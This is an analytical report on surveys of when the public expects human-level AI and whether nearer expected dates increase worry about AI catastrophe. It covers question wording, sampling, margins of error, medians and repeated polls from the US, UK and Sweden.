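# When the Public Expects Human-Level AI, and Whether Nearer Dates Bring More Worry

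## The question and the argument behind it

Researchers who study public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people when they think machines will be able to do what humans do, and how much they worry about what such machines might do to humanity. In September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on another poll from that month, in which about two-thirds saw such a risk.

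Even before the present alarm about AI, researchers were asking the public when it would reach human level. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 Americans how likely machines of roughly human ability were within 10, 20 and 50 years. The typical respondent thought such machines slightly more likely than not by 2028.

People may fear advanced AI because they expect it soon, and fear it more than they used to because the expected date has moved closer. This explanation combines several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

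### The kinds of AI, and the harm

People who disagree about dates often have different machines in mind, so the terms need fixing first.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. A single AGI system could do the work of a capable office assistant, such as drafting a letter, correcting an invoice, planning a trip, and remembering in March what the boss asked for in January. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the idea measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems out of 100 across ten mental abilities, using tests that psychologists give to people. Physical skill does not count towards the score. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and its successor GPT-5 scored 57, with both scoring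 zero for storing new long-term memories.

Human-level AI is a broader standard because it means AI that matches people at nearly all tasks or jobs, including those of the office assistant, travel agent, bookkeeper and bus driver. The Centre for the Governance of AI called it "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it for respondents as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. It asked them to ignore work that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service. Not everyone uses "human-level" this way. Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to their own AGI, and use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

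Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly everything. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat any living player. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in medicine, business, science and persuasion.

There are other competing definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists several, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who says AGI should be able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. The paper objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving around. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Whether AGI has already arrived can depend on which definition is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) tests a strong claim about existing systems against the standard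 of the well-educated adult. The claim fails because the standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and the systems that researchers had scored by 2025 were strong on knowledge but weak on memory. Members of the public who give a pollster a year for "AGI" have usually picked a definition too, but they don't say which.

AI catastrophe means harm from AI to a large part of humanity, up to extinction or permanent loss of human control. Call-centre layoffs and a chatbot's bad medical advice are harms from AI, but they aren't catastrophes in this sense. Pollsters seldom define the word. The nearest thing to a definition is an answer option in the Centre for the Governance of AI survey, where 12% said the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

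### The argument in four premises

Laid out in steps, the thought that nearer dates bring more worry looks like this:

1. The public expects advanced AI soon, and sooner than it did before 2022.
2. People give later harms less weight.
3. So a person who comes to expect AI sooner will worry more.
4. Nothing else offsets this.

Conclusion: catastrophe from AI has come to feel nearer since 2022.

The year 2022 is the dividing line because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

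Surveys that asked comparable groups the same question, in the same words, before and after 2022 would help test the claim about dates, but there are few of them. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the polling in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. Our World in Data (2026), which publishes charts of long-term trends, counts two repeated surveys by the polling firm YouGov among the few that show change over time. One of the two asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but not when.

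Testing whether people discount later harms requires experiments in which people weigh the same harm at different dates, with its size and likelihood held equal. Otherwise, a respondent who is not worried about a disaster in 2080 may simply doubt that it will happen.

To test whether expecting human-level AI sooner raises worry, researchers would have to change people's expected dates and then measure their worry, or track both in the same people for years. To test the claim that nothing offsets this effect, they would also have to measure other things that could reduce worry over the same years, such as growing familiarity with AI tools or attention to other problems.

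The third premise follows from the second only for someone who thinks AI might bring catastrophe and that the date of the catastrophe depends on when AGI arrives. Many people may not believe both. A person who expects a benign AGI in 2030 has no new reason to worry if the date moves to 2028. A catastrophe could also happen before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run cyberattacks on power grids among the systems that could come first. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with such a tool might not care when AGI arrives. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

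The argument also has a gap, because its premises are about worry and its conclusion is about how near a catastrophe feels. The two probably go together, but a person can feel that something is close and be resigned to it. A rise in worry since 2022 would fit the argument but only weakly support it, because worry can rise while expected dates stay the same. Quinnipiac's pollsters introduced their September results by pointing to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, which could frighten people who have never thought about a date.

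### What a survey can show

Nearly all the evidence on these premises comes from surveys, and a few ideas from statistics decide how much weight a result can bear.

A representative sample is a small group with the same make-up as the population it stands for. Scott Keeter, in *Public Opinion Polling Basics*, a short course from Pew, recommends random sampling, which gives everyone in the population an equal or at least a known chance of selection. Even then, some people answer less often than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. If 60% of adults have no college degree but only half the sample lacks one, the pollster counts each non-graduate as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8, so that the weighted sample matches the population.

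Surveys depend far more on weighting when respondents volunteer online, because nobody knows who had a chance to take part. Surveys about AI rely heavily on volunteers. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments, another 39% made some effort to balance the sample, and only 18% used random sampling.

The margin of error is the range around a poll's figure within which the true figure probably lies. For a simple random sample it is

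1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people who took part. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way.

Weighting widens the margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a margin of 3.48 points for 1,320 American adults. The formula alone would give 2.7, but uneven weights make the sample only about as informative as 790 people who all count equally. Margins are also wider for small groups within a poll (about 6 points for 250 people) and for comparisons over time, since both polls carry error. Between two simple random samples of 1,000, a change of less than roughly 4 points could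 easily be luck, which matters for any claim that expectations have shifted since 2022.

The margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled, not the effect of wording, which can be much larger. Keeter cites a 1994 poll in which 55% of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, while only 36% chose that view in another poll that offered good diplomacy as the alternative. The margin also leaves out the effect of people answering without having an opinion. This seems a serious problem for questions about AGI, which many respondents may never have considered. Dreksler and colleagues report that only 11% of the AI questions in their database had an "I don't know" option.

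The median and the mean can also give very different pictures of the same answers. The median is the middle answer when all are ranked from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people give the years 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2500 for human-level AI. The median is 2035, but the mean is 2127, which is not close to anyone's answer. The gap is smaller in real surveys. In a 2018 Centre for the Governance of AI survey, respondents' estimates of the likelihood of high-level machine intelligence by 2068 had a median of 88% and a mean of 80%, because a minority of doubters gave low figures that pulled the mean down.

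The third premise depends on the difference between a correlation and a randomised experiment. Suppose a survey finds that people who expect AGI sooner also worry more. This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Expecting AGI soon may cause worry. Worry may lead people to expect AGI sooner, if frightened people come to see the threat as close. Or something else, such as reading a lot of news about AI, may cause both. An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher randomly assigns people to hear different messages. Apart from the message, the groups then differ only by chance, so a clear difference in worry afterwards must come from the message.

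The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment of this kind, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read a timeline placing job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Unlike an ordinary poll, this design can test whether a nearer date causes more worry. But the timelines were about unemployment, and a nearer date may not affect worry about extinction in the same way as worry about losing a job.

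### Why the answer matters

Precautions against a catastrophe have to be taken before it happens, so public support for them depends on how people view an event that has not yet occurred. That support currently looks broad. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults hold the view in the title, and that about 8 in 10 think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% would have companies stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

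If expected dates drive this support, it should grow when prominent people forecast AGI within a few years and shrink when they push their forecasts back. Campaigners for precaution would then gain support by stressing early dates, but lose it once those dates had passed without AGI. If dates matter little, the support must have another cause, possibly distrust. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and new forecasts would not obviously change that.

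People can also believe in a danger without acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Making the danger feel closer might not change that. According to UC Merced's summary of the Menon and Zhang experiment, shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the groups that read any of the three timelines became somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but their policy views did not change.

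## What an expected arrival date measures

The same person can honestly answer "a 20% chance by 2035" to one question about human-level AI and "never" to another. It therefore helps to know which questions people were asked before judging whether the public's expected dates have moved closer.

### Ways of asking

Researchers ask about arrival dates in four main ways. In a fixed-year question, they name a date and ask how likely the event is by then. In a fixed-probability question, they name a likelihood and ask for the date by which the event would reach it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, used both for a list of AI milestones. Respondents estimated either how likely each milestone was within 1, 5 and 10 years, or how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

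Other surveys ask respondents to pick from a list of periods, such as "in 6–10 years". This needs no arithmetic, but it only shows which period contains the median, and people with no idea may take the list as a hint about which answers are sensible. The remaining method is to ask first whether human-level AI will ever arrive, and then to ask when, but only if the respondent says yes.

In principle, fixed-year and fixed-probability questions are interchangeable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, treats both as readings from a single curve, F(t), the probability that the event has happened by year t. Respondents answer a fixed-year question by estimating F(t) for a given year, and a fixed-probability question by estimating the year in which F(t) reaches a given probability p. The curve can't fall over time, but it can level off below 100%,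 and the remaining gap is the probability that the event never happens.

In practice, the AI researchers in that survey gave different answers depending on the format for every prediction. The paper found no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* has since compared the two using data from 1,147 people who took five surveys, but it judged them by how well they measure forecasting skill. A pollster wants to find out what people believe, including people who forecast badly.

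### "Never", "already here" and "don't know"

Some people who are asked when human-level AI will arrive don't give a date, and the pollster has to decide what to do with their answers. Suppose 13 people respond. Two say it is already here, five name the years 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2060, four say never, and two don't know.

If "already here" ranks before every year and "never" after, the median for the 11 people who gave an answer is 2045. Dropping only the four who say "never" moves the median to 2030, and dropping only the two who say "already here" moves it to 2060. Counting only the people who named a year gives 2035. The same group can therefore yield medians 30 years apart, and readers could rarely tell from a headline which method produced the number.

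The two people who don't know can't be ranked. If the questionnaire doesn't offer "don't know", they have to skip the question or pick an answer. The median would move from 2045 to 2060 if both picked "never", and to 2035 if both guessed 2030.

Someone impressed by a chatbot may sincerely answer "already here" in a survey like AIMS, whose questions gave no definitions to correct them.

### Whether, when and how sure

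Anna is certain that human-level AI will come some day, but she sees only a 20% chance of it by 2035. Bo sees only a 25% chance that it will ever come, but he is 80% sure that it will come by 2035 if it comes at all. Bo's overall probability for 2035 is 0.25 × 0.80, which is also 20%, so he and Anna would give the same answer if a survey asked how likely human-level AI is by that year.

Other formats can. Asked for the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not, Anna might say 2050, while Bo has no year to give because his probability never rises above 25%. Asked whether it will ever happen, Anna says yes and Bo says no. In general,

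F(t) = q × G(t)

where q is the chance that the event ever happens and G(t) is the chance that it has happened by year t, given that it happens at all. Headlines about when the public expects AI usually mix the two.

People who give the same date can differ in how sure they are. Anna could put nearly all her probability between 2045 and 2055, or spread it over a century with the same midpoint. She might also have thought hard about her curve or made it up a moment ago. An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret, since it can mean that the person thinks the evidence is balanced or that they have no idea.

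### What 1,026 Swedes expected

A Swedish survey gives the clearest picture of "whether" and "when" as separate beliefs. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online and later mailed a paper version to those who hadn't replied. They collected 1,026 responses between 24 June and 21 October 2024, a response rate of about 25%. Random sampling makes the survey stronger than most in this field, though people interested in AI may have been more willing to take part.

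The questionnaire described six things that AI might bring about. For each, respondents said whether AI development would lead to it, and those who said yes chose one of six periods for when it would happen, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The questionnaire offered no "don't know" or "already" option. One of the six things was computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans. The paper calls this AGI, but it is closer to what this report calls human-level AI. Another was superintelligent machines that humans cannot control.

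The percentages below leave out people who skipped a question or who said yes without giving a date (77 to 89 people, depending on the question).

| What AI will bring | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never | Median, everyone | Median, those who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% | 6–10 years | 6–10 years |
| Major rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% | Never | 6–10 years |
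| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 16.4% | 3.7% | 59.7% | Never | About 10 years |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 61.3% | Never | 6–10 years |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% | Never | About 15 years |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% | Never | 11–15 years |

The medians in the last row differ because one includes the respondents who say AI will never do all jobs as well as people, and the other leaves them out. Out of every 1,000 respondents, 716 say never, so the median answer among all respondents is "never". Among the other 284, ordered from the earliest answer to the latest, the median falls at about the 142nd person. The first 131 expect such AI within ten years and the next 67 expect it in 11 to 15 years, so the median is early in that second band, at roughly 2035. A headline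 could accurately say either that the typical Swede thinks it will never happen or that the typical Swede who expects it says about 2035.

Some of the paper's summaries don't match this table. The text says 12% expected such AI within ten years, but the three earliest periods add up to 13%. The 12% may leave out the 0.7% who answered "less than 1 year", since the other two periods come to 12.4%. More misleadingly, the abstract says respondents projected AGI beyond 20 years. Only 5.4% chose that period, fewer than one in five of those who expect AGI at all. The most common answer among those who expect AGI was 6–10 years.

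The large "never" group makes it harder to detect a change since 2022. Suppose that 12 in every 100 Swedes switched from "never" to "more than 20 years". They would all now expect human-level AI sooner than before, but the median among those who expect it would move later, from the 11–15 year band to the 16–20 year band, because the new answers would all fall in the latest band. A poll that asked for a date only from people who expect human-level AI would wrongly suggest that the public now expected it later.

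The answers about superintelligence seem at odds with the answers about jobs. About 34% expect superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expect AI that can do all jobs as well as humans. Even if everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, at least 5% of respondents must expect uncontrollable superintelligence but not AI that can do every job as well as humans.

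These answers may be consistent. "All types of jobs" includes nurses, plumbers and priests, so someone who expects even one exception should answer "no". A machine could conceivably escape human control without being able to do a plumber's work. The near-term dates are also in a sensible order, with fewer people expecting superintelligence within ten years (9.5%) than AI that does all jobs (13.1%). The reversal comes from the "more than 20 years" option, which 10.8% chose for superintelligence and 5.4% for jobs.

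Still, it seems unlikely that many respondents had worked this out. A simpler explanation is that answers to the superintelligence question partly reflect a general unease about AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers, leaving out the question about jobs. The largest group, 47% of respondents, was mostly optimistic, and its members had an 11% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence. In a second group of 42%, the chance was 65%, and most members also expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. The remaining 11% expected few effects, good or bad. The method looks for contrasts, so differences between the groups are expected, but the results do show that people who expect one bad outcome tend to expect the others. For some of them, "superintelligence will come" may mean little more than "AI will turn out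 badly". If so, the answer would express their worry, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a cause.

### How far the wording moves the answer

Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their phrase about "all types of jobs" made respondents more sceptical, and there is good evidence for this from experts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some of them forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the answer was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart. (The questions also differed in their lead-up, since the researchers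 asked about occupations had first considered several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver.)

The question format also affected the answers. For the version about tasks, researchers who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. The survey assigned the formats at random, so the gap comes from how the question was asked.

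*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether the public reacts in the same way. It covers AI that has experiences such as seeing or feeling pain, rather than AI that can do people's jobs, but its comparison of formats is still useful. In May 2024, 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers each answered in one of the two formats. With fixed years, the public's median probability was 5% for the present, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. With fixed probabilities, the public's median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The public's median answers therefore gave a 60% chance by 2100 in the first format, but a 90% chance by 2075 in the second.

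The fixed-probability version didn't let anyone answer "never", which may have made its dates earlier and less reliable, according to the paper. In a separate question, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%. At least half of the public therefore thought the probability would never rise above 75%, so they had no year to give for a 90% chance.

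The two formats differed less in the middle of the curve. Smooth curves fitted to each respondent's answers gave median forecasts that did not differ significantly between formats. This suggests that the format mostly distorts the far end, where people are close to certain, but this is only one survey, and Grace and colleagues found a twofold gap in the middle. Respondents were also only moderately confident in their forecasts, with a median confidence of 52 out of 100 among the public and 51 among the researchers.

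Wording affects estimates of very small probabilities the most. The evidence is in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated risks to humanity. The institute also surveyed members of the public. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US.

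In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, a research director at the institute, explains what happened. At first, the median member of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten events of known probability, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter 600,000 times smaller than the original 2%.

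The format and the list of examples changed together, so the result doesn't show the effect of either alone. The format probably played some part. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage than when it is written as "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" might therefore accept 2% but find "1 in 50" too high and replace the 50 with a larger number. That seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000. The list seems to have had more influence, because when the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest events, several people chose the lowest number still listed.

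Those people may have been trying to say "as unlikely as anything you can name", whatever number they gave. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%. Ordinary respondents show a similar pattern. In an earlier American poll by Rethink Priorities (2024), the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. If many people write 1% to mean "hardly any chance", it would be a mistake to multiply that figure by the world's population to get expected deaths.

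Most people have some feel for the difference between a 30% chance and a 60% chance, but very little for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. This affects questions about extinction more than questions about dates, because many answers about human-level AI fall between 30% and 60%. But a fixed-year question about the next year or two can also involve very small probabilities, and those answers deserve as much suspicion as answers about extinction.

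### Are these dates real beliefs?

A sceptic could conclude from this that most people have never considered when AI will be able to do every job, that they give a date because someone has asked for one, and that a slightly different question would have produced a different date. Fors Connolly and colleagues themselves call the answers "guesses" and say it is unclear how informed they are. Karger acknowledges that the extinction results could lead a pessimist to dismiss all such numbers.

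The usual reply is that poor individual answers can still add up to a decent measure of a group. Think of each answer as

answer = leaning + effect of the wording + noise

where the leaning is a vague sense that AI is coming soon, or late, or not at all. The noise largely cancels out across many people. If one person's answer would wander by 15 years from one day to the next, the average of 1,000 people's answers would wander by only about half a year. The effect of the wording doesn't cancel out within a single survey, however large, but it does drop out of a comparison between two surveys that use the same words, as long as both groups react to those words in the same way.

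The expert surveys are an example. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years or in 34. But they had asked nearly the same questions in 2022, and the year in which the combined forecast reached 50% moved from 2060 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The shift was statistically significant among researchers who got the fixed-probability format. Even the later 2023 answer, 34 years, was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. The shift between surveys therefore seems real, even though neither 2023 answer is reliable as a date.

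The public's answers also show faint signs of a leaning. Among people questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI accounted for a bit under half of the total extinction risk when they answered in percentages and exactly half when they answered in "1 in X", even though their risk estimates were far lower in the second format. In the Swedish survey, people who gave late dates for AI that does all jobs also tended to give late dates for superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.70 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly).

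The Swedish correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some respondents may favour the top or the bottom of any list. Dates for mass unemployment and for better living standards also correlate at 0.59, although the two have little in common. The dates also have little relation to respondents' age, gender, education or self-rated knowledge of AI. Of the 24 correlations between these four traits and the six sets of dates, three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The strongest was a weak tendency for older people to expect superintelligence sooner.

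The reply also depends on people's errors being independent. A big news story during the fieldwork can push everyone's guesses in the same direction, and no sample size will cancel that out. The last weeks of the Swedish survey overlapped with the award of a Nobel Prize to the researchers behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Fors Connolly and colleagues mention the award when discussing the high hopes for medicine. Two surveys with identical wording could produce different results just because of what was in the news that month.

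On balance, the reply succeeds for trends, if the wording stays fixed and the change is large and lasts through several surveys. It gives much weaker support to the claim that nearer dates cause worry. A tendency that appears only in the average of 1,000 guesses may just be a feeling that AI is moving fast, and that feeling could raise worry without any date being involved. Someone who first thinks of 2035 when a questionnaire asks for a year can't have been worrying about that date beforehand. Asking the same people again after a few months would help to separate those who guess on the spot from those who already had a date in mind, but the Swedish researchers asked only once.

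## When the public expects human-level AI, and whether the dates have moved

In 2018, Americans who were asked when AI would reach human level typically said about 2028. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the typical answer was still about 2028. The public seems to expect advanced AI soon, at least when the question leaves "human-level" vague. There is much less evidence for the other part of the first premise, that people expect it sooner than they used to, and the argument depends equally on both parts.

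### The dates people have given

In July 2017, before its 2018 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. It also reports the results of Toby Walsh's survey of AI experts and readers of a news article about AI. In 2023 and 2024, the British polling company Public First asked people in the UK and the US when someone would first develop an AI "as smart as a human". The Sentience Institute asked Americans how many years away several kinds of AI were in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers.

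| Survey | Respondents | Kind of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI, 2017 pilot | Americans on Mechanical Turk | As successful at tasks and decisions as the average human | 44% likely by 2027, 62% by 2037 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, 2018 | 2,000 Americans | Better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 54% likely by 2028, 70% by 2038 |
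| Walsh, published 2018 | Readers of a news article | High-level machine intelligence | 50% likely by 2039 |
| Public First, UK, 2023 and 2024 | UK adults (2,000 in 2023) | Human level of intelligence | 49%, then 47%, expect it by the end of 2039 |
| Public First, US, 2023 and 2024 | American adults | As smart as a human | 56%, then 55%, expect it by the end of 2039 |
| Anthis and colleagues, AIMS, 2023 | 1,099 Americans | AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, all undefined | Median of 2 years for AGI, 5 for the other two |

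The percentages in the first three rows are the median respondent's estimates of how likely human-level AI is by a given year. Public First's percentages are shares of people. In 2024, 55% of Americans chose a date of 2039 or earlier, however sure they were.

In the 2018 survey, the middle half of respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 between 30% and 70%. To get a single date, the Centre for the Governance of AI fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2026. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave slightly lower chances. Their median was 50% for 2028 and 73% for 2068, compared with 88% for 2068 in the whole sample.

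An estimate of 54% for the nearest date is also roughly what to expect from people who have no idea. Someone without a view might call the first date fifty-fifty and then give higher chances for later dates, since the chance that AI has arrived can't be lower by a later date. If so, the public's early date partly reflects the Centre's decision to start at ten years, and starting at 20 years might have produced a later date. The results of the 2018 survey don't rule this out.

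Americans' answers to Public First barely changed between 2023 and 2024, although its summaries could give the impression that they had pushed back their date for human-level AI by several years. The share who expected it by 2039 moved by one percentage point, and 28% said in both years that it already existed. The 2023 summary reported that Americans on average expected it between 2023 and 2029, earlier than the leading prediction markets (where people bet on future events). The 2024 summary described the public as roughly aligned with prediction markets, which pointed to the 2030s. The 2023 average presumably left out people who gave no date.

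People also have their own standards for what counts as "as smart as a human". More than 40% of Americans in the 2024 poll thought an AI would have to be capable of feeling emotions to qualify. Researchers define human-level AI by the tasks it can do, so some people who gave a late date or "never" may have done so because they doubted that AI would soon, or ever, have feelings.

AIMS has the earliest dates and gave respondents the least guidance. The questionnaire defined "sentience" and "large language models" wherever they appeared, but not AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Respondents could enter a number of years, say that the AI already existed, or say that it would never exist, and the medians leave out those who said never. The median date for AGI was three years earlier than the one for human-level AI, while superintelligence and human-level AI had the same median. These dates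 are hard to reconcile. Many respondents may have read "artificial general intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which they could already use.

The missing "not sure" option matters too. In spring 2023 the same survey asked when AI would be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, and 10% answered "never". When it asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" as an option, 24% said it could not and 38% were unsure. So about 14% of respondents must have given a date for something they called impossible in the other question.

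### Five years away, every time

Of the surveys, AIMS also comes closest to measuring how expected dates changed between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. The Sentience Institute asked 1,232 Americans its question about sentient AI in late 2021 and asked 1,169 others in spring 2023. In 2023, the median estimate was five years, and 20% said AI was already sentient. Anthis and colleagues report that both figures and the share answering "never" had changed significantly since 2021, and that people expected sentient AI sooner.

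This result comes from the only question whose wording changed between the two surveys, and the paper advises caution. The paper's introduction also gives a median of five years for 2021. If that figure is right, the typical answer did not shorten.

A constant answer of five years would in fact mean that the expected date had moved later. Five years from 2021 is 2026, and five years from 2023 is 2028. In general,

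expected date = year of the survey + years away

so the date only stays put if the answer falls by one year for every year that passes. It has to fall faster than that for the date to come nearer. If a poll finds every year that the public thinks AGI is five years away, the public's date is receding as fast as the calendar advances. Most respondents probably don't experience it that way. "Five years" may simply be how people say "soon", in which case their answers would stay the same for as long as AI felt imminent.

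Public First avoids this problem by offering calendar periods, but people can still change their minds without changing the date they give. Suppose that in January 2024 Carla is certain that human-level AI will arrive between 2024 and 2033, and thinks each year equally likely. Her halfway point is the end of 2028. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by January 2027 and she has learned nothing else, she spreads her belief over the remaining seven years, and her halfway point moves to the middle of 2030. If she still says 2028, she must now think progress is faster than she had thought. An unchanged date can therefore be weak evidence that people expect faster progress than they used to. Over the single year between Public First's polls, though, the halfway point of someone like Carla would move by only about six months.

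AIMS did keep the wording of a related question, about how likely AI is to be sentient within 100 years. The average answer in 2023 was 64%, significantly higher than in 2021. This is decent evidence that Americans became more willing to believe AI will eventually be sentient, but little evidence of when they expect it. An AI could also conceivably have feelings without being able to do most people's jobs.

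### Other questions that pollsters have repeated

YouGov has asked Americans several times how likely it is that AI will "eventually become more intelligent than people". In April 2023, 57% thought this very or somewhat likely and another 6% said AI already was more intelligent, on the most natural reading of YouGov (2023). Rethink Priorities (2023) got a similar result that month using a slightly different scale, with 67% saying it was at least moderately likely.

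The combined share has since stayed below its earlier 63%. In YouGov (2024), 44% called it likely and 14% said it had already happened, a total of 58%. The total was 60% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from 47% and 13%, and 54% in YouGov's *AI* (2026), from 44% and 10%.

The 2023 poll covered all adults and had 20,810 respondents, while the later ones covered only citizens and had about 1,100 each, so the first drop may come partly from the method. The three later polls are easier to compare, and the fall from 60% to 54% is slightly more than chance would usually produce. It is odd that the share didn't rise, given how much AI improved between March 2025 and April 2026. Views of AI soured over those years, and people may be reluctant to call something they dislike intelligent.

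Because the question says "eventually", someone whose expected date moves from 2060 to 2035 would give the same answer. Answers would change if people decided that AI had already overtaken us, but the share who say so has not grown since 2024. The YouGov tracker on robots, which goes back to January 2021, has the same limitation. Its answer options, listed in Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), group someone who expects robots to overtake humans in 2030 with someone who expects it in 2130.

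A better way to detect a change is to ask the same panel the same question again. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026.

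The repeated question was about how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale that the American forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists said how likely AI was to reach each level, which gives an average expected level for each group:

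- the public went from 7.18 to 7.25, a rise of 0.07
- experts went from 7.86 to 8.06, a rise of 0.20
- superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89, a rise of 0.39.

The question asks about a fixed year, 2040, so it indirectly tests timelines. If people come to expect powerful AI in 2030 instead of 2038, more of its effects should fall before 2040, and the level of impact they expect by then should rise. Experts and superforecasters did raise their expectations, while the public's hardly changed. The test is loose, because someone could expect human-level AI by 2035 and still rank its impact with that of electricity. It also covers only nine months, long after the release of ChatGPT.

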